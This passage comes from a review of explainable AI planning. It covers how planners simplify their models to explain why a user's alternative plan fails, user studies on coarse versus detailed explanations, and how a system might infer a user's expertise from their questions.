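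In related work, *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) looks for points that every valid plan must pass through in tasks that combine separate actions with continuous change. Sreedharan and colleagues also mention work on tasks where an action can have several possible outcomes.

### Limits on cost and on the chance of success

When outcomes depend on chance, a system needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state it might end up in. A policy has an expected cost and a probability of reaching the goal, and the 2025 article by Sreedharan and colleagues covers questions about both. Its main example is a household robot that says it can't bake a cake. The robot can't do it because it has no whisk, but its planner also takes account of ingredients, other tools, arm movements, and the chance that something slips.

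The system first turns the user's question into an explanatory criterion, which is a limit that the user's alternative would have to break.

| Question | Explanatory criterion |
|---|---|
| Why does it cost so much? | No policy costs less than *X*. |
| Why can't you do it? | No policy has any chance of reaching the goal. |
| Why isn't success more likely? | No policy reaches the goal with a probability above *X*. |

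To compare its policy with a particular alternative, the system takes *X* from its own policy and applies the limit to a model that allows only the alternative. The second criterion is the third with *X* set to zero. Sreedharan and colleagues keep the second separate because people who aren't comfortable with probabilities can still ask questions based on it, and because more kinds of simplification can help answer those questions.

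Unlike HELM, the 2025 framework is mainly for users who may have all the facts but can't reason through them. Let Comp(*M*, κ) be the time someone needs to determine whether criterion κ holds in model *M*, or infinity if they can't. An "inferential capability gap" exists when this time differs between the system and the user. A useful simplification replaces *M* with a model in which the user can check κ faster.

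Nobody can calculate this time for a person, so Sreedharan and colleagues substitute the time a planning program takes to solve the model and the length of the model's description. They also assume that the user starts with no information about the model. Unlike HELM, the framework therefore doesn't infer what the user knows from their question, so an operator and an engineer who ask the same question get the same answer.

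Universal soundness keeps a simplification from creating a false limit. Let *J*\* be the lowest expected cost of any policy in a model and *P*\* the highest probability of reaching the goal. For the three criteria above, a simplification *T* is universally sound if

*J*\*(*T*(*M*)) ≤ *J*\*(*M*) and *P*\*(*T*(*M*)) ≥ *P*\*(*M*).

The simplified model may be too optimistic to support a true limit, in which case the system has to use a more detailed one.

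Sreedharan and colleagues argue that this requirement keeps explanations from giving users unwarranted trust in the system. It prevents false statements about what the robot can't do, but users may still overestimate what it can do. For example, a user who sees a model in which mixing always succeeds may buy a whisk and then wonder why the robot still fails to make batter. The article's other requirement, that the system label the model as a simplification, helps to prevent this.

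### Four ways to simplify the chef's problem

The first simplification is projection, extended to actions with uncertain outcomes. In the robot's model, mixing gives plain batter with probability 0.5, bubbly batter with probability 0.25, and no batter with probability 0.25. Deleting the fluent for bubbles makes the first two outcomes identical, so they merge into one with probability 0.75. The merged outcome takes the lower of the two costs. The robot can delete the fluents for its arm movements in the same way.

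The second is to ignore chance. The program splits each uncertain action into several actions, one for each outcome, and lets the robot choose among them. Before projection, one version of mixing would always give plain batter, another would always give batter with bubbles, and a third would always fail. If a policy has any chance of baking the cake, some run of it succeeds, and that run is a working plan in the new model. So if the new model has no working plan, the robot has no chance of baking the cake. The program can't use this model to support a claim such as "success is at most 60% likely", because every goal in it is either certain or impossible.

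The third is to replace the goal with a landmark. Any run that produces a cake must first produce batter, so making batter can't cost more than baking the cake and is at least as likely to succeed. The article reverses the probability inequality in its definition, but its proof has it right. With batter as the goal, the robot can leave out everything that happens after mixing.

The fourth is to remove irrelevant actions. The program starts with the facts that are initially true and repeatedly adds any fact that an available action could make true. It ignores chance and never removes a fact. When it can add no more facts, it deletes the actions that are still unavailable, because they can never become available. For example, the robot can use an industrial mixer only in a cake factory, which it can't reach from the house, so the program deletes that action.

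Taken literally, though, the same test would also delete ordinary mixing, because the robot can never get a whisk. The simplified model would still correctly show that the robot can't make batter, but would no longer contain the reason. Sreedharan and colleagues don't discuss this problem. In their user study, they used a different test, which works backwards from the goal and removes actions that can't contribute to it. That test would keep mixing, but would probably keep the industrial mixer too.

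If the model keeps the mixing action, the robot can give a short answer. It says that no plan will produce a cake, describes mixing and explains that it requires a whisk, and shows the user an attempt that stops at the mixing step.

### Searching from the coarsest model

The program could find the simplest model by trying every combination of simplifications, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, and it would have to solve a planning problem for each one. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this with a stratified search, which settles the projection first because deleting a fluent halves the number of possible states.

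1. Start with a model that contains only the fluents in the goal.
2. If the criterion doesn't hold, put fluents back, trying smaller sets before larger ones.
3. When the criterion first holds, compare the models with that number of fluents and choose the one that a planning program solves fastest.
4. Try ignoring chance, then replacing the goal with a landmark, then removing irrelevant actions. Keep each change only if the criterion still holds.

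Suppose that baking requires batter and mixing requires a whisk. If the model includes only the fluent for a finished cake, baking has no preconditions and the robot seems able to do it at once. The task still seems possible with the batter fluent alone added back, because mixing seems to need no equipment, or with the whisk fluent alone added back, because baking seems to need no batter. With both added back, the task becomes impossible, and the search has found its level of detail.

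Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the order matters for some of the last changes. Ignoring chance before or after choosing a landmark gives the same model, but removing irrelevant actions works best after the program has chosen the landmark, because a nearer goal makes more actions irrelevant. The search saves time but may miss the easiest model, since a model with a few more fluents might have allowed other simplifications that made it easier overall.

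The researchers tested the search on problems from the 2006 and 2008 probabilistic planning competitions, and on a task about unsolvable problems, to which they added random outcomes. They included only problems that existing programs could solve within 30 minutes.

| Criterion | Task | Description size, before and after | Solving time, before and after | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Blocksworld | 67.4 → 25.4 | 1.65 s → 1.22 s | 97 s |
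| Cost | Elevators | 75.4 → 7.9 | 58.0 s → 1.09 s | 10 s |
| Cost | Zenotravel | 81.0 → 26.2 | 534 s → 1.26 s | 11,357 s |
| No chance of success | Bottleneck | 145 → 116 | 60.4 s → 1.62 s | 56 s |
| Limited chance | Horizon-constrained Blocksworld | 115 → 63.2 | 1.03 s → 0.88 s | 6,477 s |
| Limited chance | Drive | 422 → 51.0 | 0.06 s → 0.13 s | 1.3 s |
| Limited chance | Exploding Blocksworld | 77.4 → 19.1 | 53.6 s → 0.17 s | 12 s |

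The descriptions became 20% to 90% shorter, depending on the task. The planning programs solved the simplified models faster in every task except Drive, where the description shrank by almost 90% but the solving time doubled. Description length and solving time, the two substitutes for human effort, can therefore give opposite results, and the experiment doesn't show which is closer to what a person would find easy.

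In four of the seven tasks, the search took longer than solving the original problem. For Zenotravel, simplifying the problems took more than three hours, though solving them took about nine minutes. Finding landmarks was the slowest of the four simplifications. It averaged 1 to 22 seconds in the five tasks reported, while each of the others took less than a hundredth of a second, so the hours of searching probably went mostly into solving candidate models.

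The criteria were also fairly easy to establish. For cost, the program only had to show that no policy costs less than 5, and for limited chance, that success isn't certain. Someone comparing two similar policies would ask about a much narrower difference, which would probably leave less room to simplify.

### Removing obstacles until two plans are equally good

The methods described so far look for a simple model in which the alternative still fails. Krarup and colleagues instead look for one in which it succeeds, by relaxing the task until the two plans are equally good. In an example from their 2026 article, the user of a delivery system asks why it chose Truck 1 instead of Truck 2. Requiring Truck 2 makes the plan longer, but saying that Truck 2 takes a longer route only describes the difference. Truck 2 could do the job just as well if a bridge had no weight limit, so the program gives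 the weight limit as the cause.

HELM removes a fluent from the whole model. Krarup and colleagues' method can also make smaller changes. It can remove a predicate only from the actions' preconditions, let an action take any length of time, or let a scheduled event happen at any time.

Many changes can make two plans equally good, so the 2026 article defines two measures for comparing them. Let π be the best plan for the original task and π_c the best plan under the user's constraint. After a change α, the best plans are π_α and π_cα. Let *M* be the cost of a plan and *D* the absolute difference in cost between two plans. Then

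Convergence = 1 − *D*(π_α, π_cα) / *D*(π, π_c)

Perturbation = *D*(π, π_α) / *M*(π).

Convergence measures how much of the difference the change removes, and perturbation measures how much the change alters the original plan's cost. The best explanation has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0. If the constrained task has no solution, the program uses a very large number in place of the missing plan's cost.

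Suppose that in the bridge example the best plan takes 20 minutes and the best plan with Truck 2 takes 30.

| Change to the task | Best plan | Best plan with Truck 2 | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bridge's weight limit | 20 min | 20 min | 1 | 0 |
| Let driving take no time | 4 min | 4 min | 1 | 0.8 |
| Remove roadworks on the long route | 20 min | 25 min | 0.5 | 0 |
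| Open a closed tunnel that only Truck 1 fits through | 15 min | 30 min | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The weight limit is the best explanation. Letting driving take no time also closes the gap, but only by turning the task into a different one. The last row shows that convergence can be negative, since a change may improve the original plan and leave the constrained one as it was. Krarup and colleagues state that it can't be, because simplifying a task never makes its best plan worse.

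A good score doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. In the 2024 tests, the program evaluated 585 combinations of changes to the meat-delivery problem and found that 489 made the plans about equally good. It rated eight of these as optimal, using a ranking that favours small changes and little effect on the original plan's cost. One of the eight was the obvious answer, that the meat spoils, but the first one the program found was to remove the predicate that records which truck the food is in. The refrigerated truck could then keep the meat fresh while the other truck delivered it. This makes the plans equal, but few people would accept it as the reason.

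The program starts from the detailed task and tries single changes before combinations. Across six problems, it took between 20 seconds and nearly three hours to find a first explanation. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) rule out some candidates early and try more natural ones first, based on their study of how people explain plans.

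The two approaches can give different answers, as the slowest problem shows. A rover had to collect both rock and soil but had equipment for neither. Krarup and colleagues' program listed both missing capabilities, because the task remains impossible until the rover has both. The unsolvability method would need to list only one, since lacking either makes the task impossible. One is enough for a user who wants to know why the rover can't do the task, but an engineer who wants to equip the rover needs to know both.

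## Do people understand coarser explanations better?

HELM leaves out details on the assumption that people find coarser explanations easier to use. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this in their 2021 and 2025 articles, and both times the people who saw less detail finished sooner. However, psychologists have often found that people rate detailed explanations more highly than general ones.

### A puzzle with hidden rules

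In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues had 28 students at Arizona State University play a variant of Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing any boxes. The students had five minutes to finish and knew which actions they could take, but not what those actions required or did. Whenever a player tried an action that wasn't possible, the program treated the moves so far as a foil and explained why the foil failed.

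Half the players received concrete explanations, which included the full state of the game, all the preconditions of the failed action, and the whole model of the task. The other half saw the same kinds of information after projection. The program picked one of the unmet preconditions at random and kept its predicate. A player who failed again saw the new predicate along with the earlier ones, so these explanations grew with each mistake but never became as detailed as the concrete ones.

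Afterwards, the players filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. They rated six kinds of demand on a 20-point scale, then compared them in pairs to decide how much each should count. Higher scores mean a heavier workload.

| Measure | Concrete explanations | Abstract explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 200.9 s | 163.5 s |
| Total workload | 10.15 | 8.43 |
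| Mental demand | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 2.19 |
| Time pressure | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Effort | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Performance | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| Physical demand | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The six scales add up to the total, and mental demand accounts for 1.49 of the 1.71-point difference. Each figure combines a rating with a weight, so the players with abstract explanations may have found the game less mentally demanding, or they may have thought mental demand mattered less than the other five. They also scored worse on the performance scale, meaning they were less happy with how they had done, even though they finished 19% faster.

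Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant, but they report no statistical test and no measure of how much the players' times varied. With 14 players in each group, a gap of 37 seconds would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation within each group was below about 48 seconds. The game took three minutes on average and could take up to five, so the standard deviation may well have been larger.

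The researchers chose the predicate at random so that neither group would wait longer for explanations. The explanations were still valid, but some were probably longer than those a HELM search would have found. The experiment may therefore understate how much a minimal explanation would help.

It also doesn't show whether the shorter explanations helped because there was less to read or because they singled out a fact the player needed. The concrete explanations listed the unmet preconditions too, but surrounded them with the rest of the model. Showing a third group the full model with the relevant predicate highlighted would have separated the two effects.

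The game also differs from HELM's usual setting, where users question a plan that the system has proposed. The players all started without knowing the game's rules and learned them by trial and error.

### A trip to the airport

The 2025 experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues was larger and included a test of understanding. They recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned 30 to each of six conditions. Everyone read a dialogue between a traveller who has to catch a flight and a system that estimates how long the journey will take. The traveller asks why it can't take just an hour, and the system replies with a description of a model and one sample run.

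The full model had 11 actions, four of them with uncertain outcomes. One group read about this model and another about a version with all four of the article's simplifications. Each remaining group read about a version with all but one of the simplifications. Participants then chose from five options for how the traveller could speed up the trip. Two options were right, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it included at least one of them, so a single random choice would succeed 40% of the time. In each group, the two fastest people with all the right answers won a $5 bonus.

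| Explanation | Characters | Valid participants | Correct | Average time | Published p-value | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 27 | 22 | 238 s | – | 85% |
| Chance left in | 1,805 | 27 | 23 | 281 s | 0.096 | 81% |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 2,274 | 27 | 24 | 370 s | 0.0022 | 81% |
| Final goal instead of a landmark | 2,429 | 24 | 17 | 249 s | 0.343 | 67% |
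| No projection | 3,211 | 24 | 20 | 300 s | 0.029 | 67% |
| Full model | 4,596 | 21 | 18 | 394 s | 0.00042 | 90% |

Each p-value is the probability that a group's time would differ from the first group's by at least as much as it did if the two explanations were equally quick to use. People who answered correctly took 40% less time with the fully simplified explanation than with the full model, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

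The evidence for projection, the simplification that HELM uses, is weaker. When the researchers left it out, the average time rose from 238 to 300 seconds. The p-value of 0.029 is below 0.05 but above 0.01, the threshold after a standard correction for five comparisons. The results for the full model and for irrelevant actions pass this stricter test.

The published p-values may also be too low. The article describes its tests as two-tailed, meaning they count differences in either direction. But with the published margins of error, a two-tailed test of the 11-second gap for the landmark condition should give a p-value of about 0.6, not 0.343. The article's figures are consistent if the tests were one-tailed, counting only differences in the expected direction, and the margins describe 90% intervals instead of the stated 95%. The two-tailed p-value for projection would then be about 0.058,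 above even the uncorrected threshold, while the other two results would still pass.

Simplification had no clear effect on whether people answered correctly. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a drastic fall in correct answers with the full model, from 22 to 18. But they excluded people who failed a check question or ran out of time, nine from the full-model group and only three from the fully simplified one, so the comparison depends on whether those people are counted.

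| People counted | All four simplifications | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid participants only | 22 of 27 (81%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Everyone recruited | 22 of 30 (73%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

If the longer text made people run out of time, excluding them hides some of its harm, but if they weren't paying attention, including them makes the full model look worse than it is. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

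The time saved may be mostly reading time. The full model's text is about 3,100 characters longer, or roughly 500 words, which would take a little over two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The difference between the groups was 156 seconds. Saving that time is useful, but it doesn't by itself show that people understood better.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that length can't be the whole explanation, because some groups with more text finished sooner. For example, participants in the landmark condition read the same model description as the group with irrelevant actions, followed by a longer sample run, but took an average of 249 seconds instead of 370. But these averages include only people who answered correctly, 17 of 24 in the landmark condition and 24 of 27 in the other, so the landmark average may be lower partly because slower readers answered incorrectly and were left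 out.

Satisfaction was highest with the full model, at 90% (19 of 21 people) compared with 85% (23 of 27) in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the full model's length may have impressed people while slowing them down, and they take the result as further evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. But if one fewer person had been satisfied with the full model, the two rates would have been almost equal.

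### How people explain plans themselves

Krarup and colleagues (2026) studied how people explain differences between plans. They collected 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words from 20 participants, including engineers, a carer and a therapist. For each feature an explanation mentioned, they treated removing that feature as an abstraction, and they compared the results with six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
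|---|---|
| H1. Explanations correspond to abstractions. | 151 of 160 (94%) |
| H2. The abstractions remove the whole difference between the plans. | 159 of 265 abstractions (60%) |
| H3. Abstractions that do so leave the original plan's cost unchanged. | 127 of 159 (80%) |
| H4. An explanation uses a single abstraction. | 71 of 151 (47%) |
| H5. The information comes from the task, the question, the plans, or reasoning about them. | 88% of the text |
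| H6. Explanations give a cause instead of just describing the difference. | 123 of 160 (77%) |

Krarup and colleagues tested all of these hypotheses except H5 against a baseline of 50%. They found support for H1, H2, H3 and H6, but not for H4. They present the study as exploratory and leave proper tests to later work.

The figure for H1 is high largely because of how the researchers counted abstractions. If someone says that a truck can't cross a bridge because of the weight limit, mentioning the limit counts as an abstraction because the researchers can delete that fact from the model. Almost any explanation that mentions a precondition or the length of an action would count in the same way. The result suggests that people pick out particular features of a task, as HELM does, but it doesn't show that they think in terms of a coarser model.

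For H4, more than half the explanations that contained an abstraction used at least two. This is some evidence against the idea that the shortest sufficient answer is the natural one. Krarup and colleagues still recommend minimal explanations, but the H4 result doesn't support that.

The extra material wasn't always useful, though. Of the 265 abstractions, 58 removed only part of the difference between the plans and 48 removed none of it. In one task, a satellite took longer to photograph several objects when it had to use a particular instrument. Many participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate the extra instrument, but the satellite could do both while busy with something else. A system that imitated human explanations too closely would repeat mistakes like this one.

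The researchers saw no notable difference between participants with different backgrounds, but with only 20 people, they could easily have missed one. All the participants had also read the same full description of each task, so an engineer had no more information about the satellite than a carer did.

### Why detail often gets better ratings

In one experiment from *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation* (Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues, 2017), people rated concrete explanations higher than abstract ones. The study tested whether people agree with some philosophers' view that a good explanation leaves out every detail that made no difference to the outcome. In this experiment, 60 participants read descriptions of 12 everyday events and rated explanations of them on a slider from poor to excellent. For a road accident, the concrete explanation was that the driver had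 drunk eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic, and the abstract one was that he had drunk an excessive amount of alcohol. Concrete explanations scored 77 on average, and abstract ones 67.

The preference reversed when the concrete term meant little to a non-specialist. In a further experiment with 36 people, one explanation gave ethyl chloride as the cause of a warehouse fire and another gave a highly flammable material. The abstract explanations scored 83 and the concrete ones 68, and people preferred the abstract version in 11 of 12 cases. This is consistent with giving an engineer and an operator different answers, but the experiment included no specialists who would have recognised the chemical.

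These experiments don't directly contradict HELM, because they test a different kind of abstraction. Bechlivanidis and colleagues replaced a precise term with a vague one, while projection deletes some facts and leaves the rest as they were. The rover's message that it needs its battery above 75%, for example, is quite concrete. Bechlivanidis and colleagues also ran experiments closer to projection, and in these people didn't seem to mind surplus detail very much. Adding a fact that had nothing to do with the outcome, such as the name of the bar where the driver had been drinking, lowered the average rating from 76 to 70 with one set of events. It made no significant difference with another set, or in two earlier experiments about a landslide and a poor strawberry harvest.

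Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that the preference may depend on what the listener wants to do. A policymaker trying to prevent accidents may want a general explanation, while an insurance agent handling a claim may want the particulars. Details might also help people picture what happened. Aronowitz and Lombrozo note in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation* that people often answer why-questions with stories with concrete details and an order of events. HELM's sample runs of a failing foil have a similar form.

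Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) reply that these findings concern everyday events, whereas a planning system may reason at a level of detail too hard for its users to follow. This distinction is reasonable, and the ethyl chloride result supports it, but a study of an actual reasoning system supports it only partly.

In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with a program that detects events such as illegal fishing and records each step of its reasoning. They wrote three rules for shortening these records. The first removes repeated facts and trivial logical steps, the second removes the general rules that link facts to conclusions, and the third removes background knowledge. In an online study, participants rated pairs of explanations at different levels of detail, and the researchers analysed the answers of 111 people.

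People generally rated the more detailed explanation higher, up to a point. The complete record did no better than the version without repetitions and trivial steps, and 65% of the people who compared the two found no additional information in the complete record. Participants valued the general rules because these showed how the facts fitted together. Opinions on background knowledge were mixed, and participants complained when it was obvious, for example when an explanation of a heatwave included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 25.

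Five people with a defence background had similar views. They didn't want explanations to repeat things or state common sense, but one was glad to learn that "illegal fishing activities", as legally defined, need not involve any fish. The dislike of obvious facts could be a problem for HELM, whose explanations often include things the user already knows. A user who receives all eight statements about "rover at the lander" may react as the online participants did to the heatwave explanation.

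People may also want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains, as Lim and Oppenheimer propose in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*. The article also discusses Zemla and colleagues' argument that earlier experiments may have found a preference for simple explanations because they used artificial scenarios, such as one about aliens. Given real questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, people preferred explanations with more causes. People may similarly expect a long answer about a plan with many steps, even if a single fact is enough to rule out the alternative they have in mind.

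### Making better decisions with less

Ratings show what people like, but Blom and colleagues acknowledge that their study didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) measured this in *Less is more* by asking people to choose the best advice for someone in an everyday situation, such as wanting to lose weight. Some participants saw a complex diagram of causes and effects, some saw only the part relevant to the question, and some saw no diagram.

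| Experiment | No diagram | Complex diagram | Relevant part only | Relevant part highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, 263 people | 68% | 68% | 84% | – |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 59% | 60% | 73% | – |
| Body weight, 253 people | 65% | 62% | – | 76% |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 66% | 65% | – | 81% |

The complex diagram did not improve people's choices, even though it contained the answer. Showing only the relevant part did, and so did highlighting that part within the complex diagram. Adding a little unnecessary information to the simple diagrams made choices worse. These results suggest that people may benefit mainly from knowing where to look, which could also explain the Sokoban result. If so, a system could keep the full model on the screen and highlight the part that makes the foil fail.

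This is better evidence for HELM's premise than either planning study, though it concerns diagrams instead of plans. The researchers prepared each simple diagram with the correct answer in mind, which made the answer easier to spot. HELM has the same advantage when it answers a foil, because it can identify which fact rules the foil out.

Simplifying can also push people towards a particular choice. In one question, participants chose how someone could lose weight. Two of the options were adding vegetables to recipes and skipping television adverts. Without a diagram, 96% chose the vegetables, and with the complex diagram, 85% did. With a simple diagram showing only how adverts affect weight through what people eat, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% chose to skip the adverts. Kleinberg and Marsh don't regard either choice as wrong, but removing the other causes made the adverts seem more important.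 Similarly, a user who hears only about the rover's battery might see it as the mission's main constraint.

### Matching detail to the person

Less detail can help, but people often ask for more. One solution is to let them choose, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), participants learned how to change the properties of flasks and decided at each step how finely to observe them. They chose the medium level for 43% of their decisions, the fine level for 38% and the coarse level for 19%. They tended to start with fine observations and move towards the medium level, which gave all the detail the task required. But in Kleinberg and Marsh's last experiment, the people who sought out the most complex information made worse decisions, and simple diagrams still worked best. People may be better at finding the right level when they can try several in a row.

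The right level also depends on what the listener has to decide. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) illustrates this with a pigeon that pecks at red targets of any shade. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "because the target was scarlet" and "because the target was red" are both true explanations. The second is better for someone deciding which targets to buy, because it implies that crimson ones will work too. A foil gives HELM no information about what the person will do with the answer.

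Neither of Sreedharan and colleagues' experiments grouped people by expertise or compared two short explanations meant for different listeners. In the 2025 study, everyone in a group read the same text. In the 2021 game, one group got abstract explanations that depended on each player's mistake, but the other group saw the full model instead of an equally short answer to someone else's mistake. Vasileiou and Yeoh came closer by basing explanations on each user's vocabulary. The HELM experiments compared less detail with full detail, so they don't show whether the operator would do better with the answer about the samples, and the engineer with the answer about the motor, than if the rover swapped the two answers.

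## How well does the method serve a user whose expertise cannot be observed?

In the basic setting, HELM gives the shortest correct answer to a foil without knowing who is asking. Whether it suits the person's expertise depends on how much the rover can learn about that person from the foil, and the rover can learn less than the method's name suggests.

### What the rover can infer from a foil

If a foil works in the user's model, the user lacks every fluent that blocks it, or at least didn't apply those fluents when suggesting the foil. The user could still have or lack any of the other fluents. If a user might lack any of *n* fluents and *b* of them block the foil, 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ of the 2ⁿ models in a full lattice remain possible. In the rover example, one of the five fluents blocks the naive foil, so 16 of the 32 models remain.

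Each of the other four fluents is present in eight of these models and missing from eight, so the rover has no more reason than before to think that the user knows about the storage unit or the solar panels. The most naive model, which lacks all five fluents, always remains, so HELM can't rule out that a complete beginner asked the question, however expert it sounds.

The engineer's foil contains evidence that HELM doesn't use. It includes a step to charge from the solar cells, which makes sense only to someone who thinks that sampling needs more charge. But HELM tests only whether the foil works, and it also works in models without the battery requirement, where the charging step is pointless. If the rover assumed that people don't suggest pointless steps, it could discard those models too, leaving eight that all include the 75% threshold. Its answer would still be about the panels, since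 nothing else blocks the foil, but it would have inferred that the engineer knows about the threshold.

HELM gives two people the same answer if they raise the same foil, so it fits its answers to people only indirectly, through the questions they ask. In the Mars example, an operator and an engineer might both ask why the rover doesn't go straight to the vantage point. Since the foil seems workable to both, HELM assumes that neither knows about dropping off the samples or recalibrating the motor, and it gives both of them whichever fact takes fewer changes to describe. The example calls for telling the operator about the samples and the engineer about the motor, which HELM can't do when their foils are the same.

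Sreedharan and colleagues nevertheless claim in their 2021 article that the system can estimate a user's expertise from their questions and explain at a level close to it. The best defence of this claim is that experts and beginners ask different questions. An engineer who knows about the battery won't normally raise the naive foil, so the engineer and a beginner will usually get different answers without the rover having to identify them. This is plausible, but the foils in the HELM experiments came from planning programs or from the researchers, so the experiments provide no data on how experts' questions differ from beginners'.

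The article also suggests using earlier interactions. Once the rover has explained the battery threshold, it can discard every model that lacks this fact. This gives the rover positive evidence of what the user knows, which a foil can't provide. But in basic HELM, this evidence never changes the next answer. If the user's next foil works in their updated model, only facts they still lack can block it, and the rover would have chosen among those facts anyway. Earlier interactions help more when the shortest explanation depends on what the user knows, as in the example of the two hilly locations.

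### When the best answer depends on the user

Sreedharan and colleagues state that uncertainty about the user's model causes "no loss of optimality". This holds only if a fact takes the same effort to explain to everyone who doesn't know it, however familiar they are with the concepts involved.

Suppose the fact about the samples, A, takes 3 units of effort for everyone. The fact about the motor, B, takes 2 for users who already know what recalibration is and 5 for users who don't. Either fact alone rules out the foil. The best answer is then B for the first group and A for the second, although both groups ask the same question and lack the same two facts.

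If *q* is the chance that the user knows about recalibration, the average cost of B is

2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q*,

which is below 3 only if *q* is greater than 2/3. The table compares each choice with the average cost if the rover could see which group the user belonged to.

| Chance that the user knows the concept | Always A | Always B | Best answer for each user | Loss from not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
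| 1/4 | 3 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 9/10 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The last column also gives the most effort worth spending to find out what the user knows. With these effort values, the rover should ask "Do you know what recalibration is?" only if the question takes the user less than two-thirds of a unit of effort. The loss is greatest when the two answers are equally good on average, and it shrinks as the rover becomes more certain about the user.

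Earlier questions could supply some of that certainty. Suppose half of all users know about recalibration, and they are three times as likely as the others to suggest charging from the solar cells. When a user makes that suggestion, the chance that they know about recalibration rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The average cost of B then falls to 2.75, which makes B the better answer. The idea that experts ask different questions could work this way in practice, but the designer would need to know how often each kind of user asks each kind of question. A model lattice records which users are possible but not how likely they are.

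### Users who misreason, lack the words or know more

A user may know every relevant fact and still suggest a plan that fails. In an invented example, an engineer wants the rover to reset at the lander, drive to w1, sample rock, empty its storage unit and sample soil. She knows that each sampling needs the battery above 75% and leaves it below that level, but she doesn't realize that this rules out the second sampling. HELM would select the battery fluent and describe its starting value and all its uses, which she already knows. The useful answer is one sentence: "After I sample the rock, my battery is too low to sample the soil."

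That sentence is an explanatory witness, extra material that shows how a fact makes a foil fail. In their 2025 article, Sreedharan and colleagues divide witnesses into proofs, examples such as a sample run, and counterfactual cases in which the conclusion would not hold. A sample run would show the engineer where her plan stops. A counterfactual witness could show her that the plan would work with a second reset before the soil. For someone who has reasoned wrongly, the witness is the main part of the explanation, and the list of facts is mostly redundant.

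The rover can't tell from a first foil whether the user lacks a fact or has misapplied it. It could tell later if it kept a record of what it had explained. When a user who has been told about the battery threshold makes another suggestion that ignores it, the suggestion fails in every remaining model, so strictly HELM has no model to start from. A sensible system would take this as a sign that the user had forgotten, misunderstood or failed to apply the fact, and would point to the failing step instead of repeating the description.

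Predicting such mistakes would require a model of how people reason. Sreedharan and colleagues consider using psychological models of limited reasoning, or learning from data how long people take to check a claim, but they found no existing technique of either kind that they could apply directly.

A different problem arises when the user doesn't have the words for the missing fact. HELM can represent this user by leaving the unfamiliar fluent out of their model, but it fixes the gap by putting the fluent back, which means using the unfamiliar word. The 2025 article acknowledges that people and systems may use different vocabularies. It suggests that the system might have to translate its model into other terms, but cautions that the parts of the new model may then be hard to match to those of the original.

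The user may also know more than the system. Suppose the engineer who suggests charging from the solar cells knows that mission control can activate the panels remotely, but the rover's model doesn't include this. Her suggestion would work, but it fails in the rover's model, so the rover replies that the panels are not activated and counts the question as answered. No model in the lattice represents what she knows, because every one is a coarser version of the rover's own. The extension for users with false beliefs doesn't cover her either if her model contains fluents that the rover's lacks.

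The rover's answer could still be useful to her, because it reveals the assumption she needs to correct, but HELM has no step in which the rover accepts a correction. HELM works better when the user has the same information as the rover but has found a better plan, because the program can confirm that the plan is better by running it in its own model. The rover cannot detect that a user is better informed. The 2025 article covers only cases where the system can check a claim faster than the person can, although it notes that the reverse is possible in theory.

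### Explaining in words the user knows

A conformant explanation works in every model the user might have, but it doesn't solve the problem of familiarity. The facts about the samples and the motor would both work for every user, so requiring conformance doesn't help in choosing between them.

*PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) proposes that the user tell the system which task-specific terms they know. Vasileiou and Yeoh argue that both ways of estimating the user's model for model reconciliation cause problems. If the system includes only what it is sure the user knows, the estimate is nearly empty and the explanations become too long. If it includes guesses, the explanations may make no sense to the user. Using the user's vocabulary is a compromise, since someone who knows more of the terms probably knows more about the task. *PLEASE* acknowledges that a person may know a word without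 knowing how it relates to the task.

Their method represents the task as a set of logical statements. An explanation consists of statements to add to the user's knowledge and statements to remove from it, so that the conclusion in question follows. The method then simplifies the added statements with an operation called forgetting, which eliminates a term but keeps what follows from it. Forgetting a term *x* takes two steps:

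1. Keep every statement that doesn't mention *x*.
2. Replace the statements that do mention *x* with all the conclusions that come from combining one that contains *x* with one that contains "not *x*".

In the rover example, three statements would explain why the naive foil fails:

- Sampling rock requires the battery to be above 75%.
- The battery will be above 75% only if the rover resets at the lander.
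- The suggested plan has no reset.

Let *s* stand for sampling, *c* for a sufficient charge and *r* for a reset. Then the first two statements are "not *s*, or *c*" and "not *c*, or *r*". Forgetting *c* combines them into "not *s*, or *r*", which means sampling rock requires a reset. The explanation now has two statements and doesn't mention the battery, but it still shows that the foil fails.

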